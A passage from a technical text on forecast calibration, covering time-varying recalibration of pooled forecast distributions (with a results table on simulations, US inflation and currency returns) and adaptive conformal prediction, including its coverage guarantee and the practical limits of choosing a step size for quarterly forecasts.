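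The correction can also make forecasts worse when the pattern of errors changes. With the pandemic years included, adding half the last error increased the typical unemployment error by 16%. In a simulation, the correlation between successive errors fell from 0.8 to 0.2 for one forecaster and from 0.6 to 0.1 for the other. After the change, adding half the last error increased the mean squared error by 11%. Estimating the best fraction from the whole record increased it by 21%, because most of the record came from before the change.

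### Recalibration that changes over time

One response is to give recent outcomes more weight. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, apply an adjustable curve $\tau_t$ to the pooled distribution $F_t$, which gives the new distribution $\tau_t(F_t(y))$. The beta transformation is one such curve. A more flexible kind, made of several joined pieces, can correct distributions with more than one peak.

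The curve changes the logarithmic score by $\log\tau_t'(u_t)$, where $u_t$ is the PIT of the original forecast and $\tau_t'$ is the slope of the curve. The curve therefore helps when it is steep at the PITs that occur often. After each outcome, Wu and Griffin adjust the curve's parameters in the direction that would have most improved the latest score. One part of each adjustment is permanent and the other fades. They run five versions that adjust at different speeds, including one that never changes, and give more weight to the versions with better recent scores.

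This method can respond only after the PITs have changed. Wu and Griffin therefore add a small neural network that adjusts the curve based on the shape of the current forecast, for instance when the pool suddenly becomes wider. They compare both methods with a static curve, which they refit regularly to all past PITs. The table gives average interval scores (lower is better) for 95% intervals with the beta curve.

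| Setting | Original pool | Static curve | Curve updated from past PITs | Updated curve with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: pool always too narrow | 3.74 | 3.60 | 3.72 | 3.69 |
| Simulation: forecasters' disagreement switches between low and high | 4.65 | 4.29 | 3.53 | 3.43 |
| US inflation, full evaluation period | 1.46 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.37 |
| US inflation, shorter period of 100 quarters | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.08 | 1.15 |

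The static curve is best when the pool's miscalibration is constant over time, because it uses the whole record and the updated curves keep reacting to noise. By the logarithmic score, the curve updated from past PITs was worse than the static curve in six of the seven simulated settings. The exception was the setting in the second row, where the pool is too narrow at some times and too wide at others. These two faults nearly cancel in a histogram of all the PITs, so the static curve corrects little and a check of overall calibration could miss the problem.

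The inflation results test more directly whether the past is a good guide. Over the full period, the pool tended to forecast too much inflation, and the static curve improved its intervals slightly. In the shorter period, the static curve made them worse, though not statistically significantly. The curve updated from past PITs improved the intervals significantly, by 9% in the full period and 8% in the shorter one.

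Updating is unlikely to help when there is little to correct. For monthly returns on nine currencies, the original pool was already close to calibrated. None of the updating methods significantly improved its logarithmic score, and some made it significantly worse. Updating can also make successive PITs related, because each PIT changes the next curve. In one simulation, every test for independence over time failed as a result.

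Wu and Griffin also mention a 2024 study of wind power by van der Meer and colleagues, who updated a beta-transformed pool after each outcome. This pool outperformed the best fixed combination chosen in hindsight. Wind power forecasts come far more often than quarterly economic ones, so there are more chances to learn from each change.

### Adaptive conformal prediction

Conformal intervals can adapt too. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that changes the nominal level after every outcome. With a target miss rate $\alpha$, the miss rate for the next interval is

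$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the last interval missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. A miss makes the next interval wider, and a success makes it slightly narrower. The step size $\gamma$ sets the speed.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the changes over $N$ forecasts:

$$\text{average miss rate}-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{N+1}}{\gamma N}.$$

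The level $\alpha_t$ can't drift far. If it falls to zero or below, the interval is infinite and must contain the outcome, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it reaches 1, the interval is empty and must miss the outcome, so $\alpha_t$ falls again. The right side therefore shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, even if the errors change unpredictably.

The guarantee is weak for short records. With a target miss rate of 5% and a step size of 0.05, it limits the difference between the average miss rate and the target to 2 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts, but only to 50 points after 40. It also guarantees nothing about any single interval, and a mixture of infinite and empty intervals could satisfy it.

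The step size is hard to choose for quarterly forecasts. With a step size of 0.05, one miss reduces the next interval's nominal miss rate from 5% to 0.25%, and a finite conformal interval at that level needs at least 399 validation cases. A step size of 0.005 reduces the rate only to 4.5%, but the method adjusts slowly. Suppose the standard deviation of normal errors rises by 25% and the validation errors all date from before the change. Coverage falls to 88%, and the nominal miss rate has to fall to 1.4% to restore it to 95%. With the smaller step, that reduction takes more than 100 forecasts on average, or over 25 years of a quarterly survey. Replacing old validation errors with new ones as outcomes arrive would speed up the adjustment, but also discarding all the errors from before the change would leave a smaller record.
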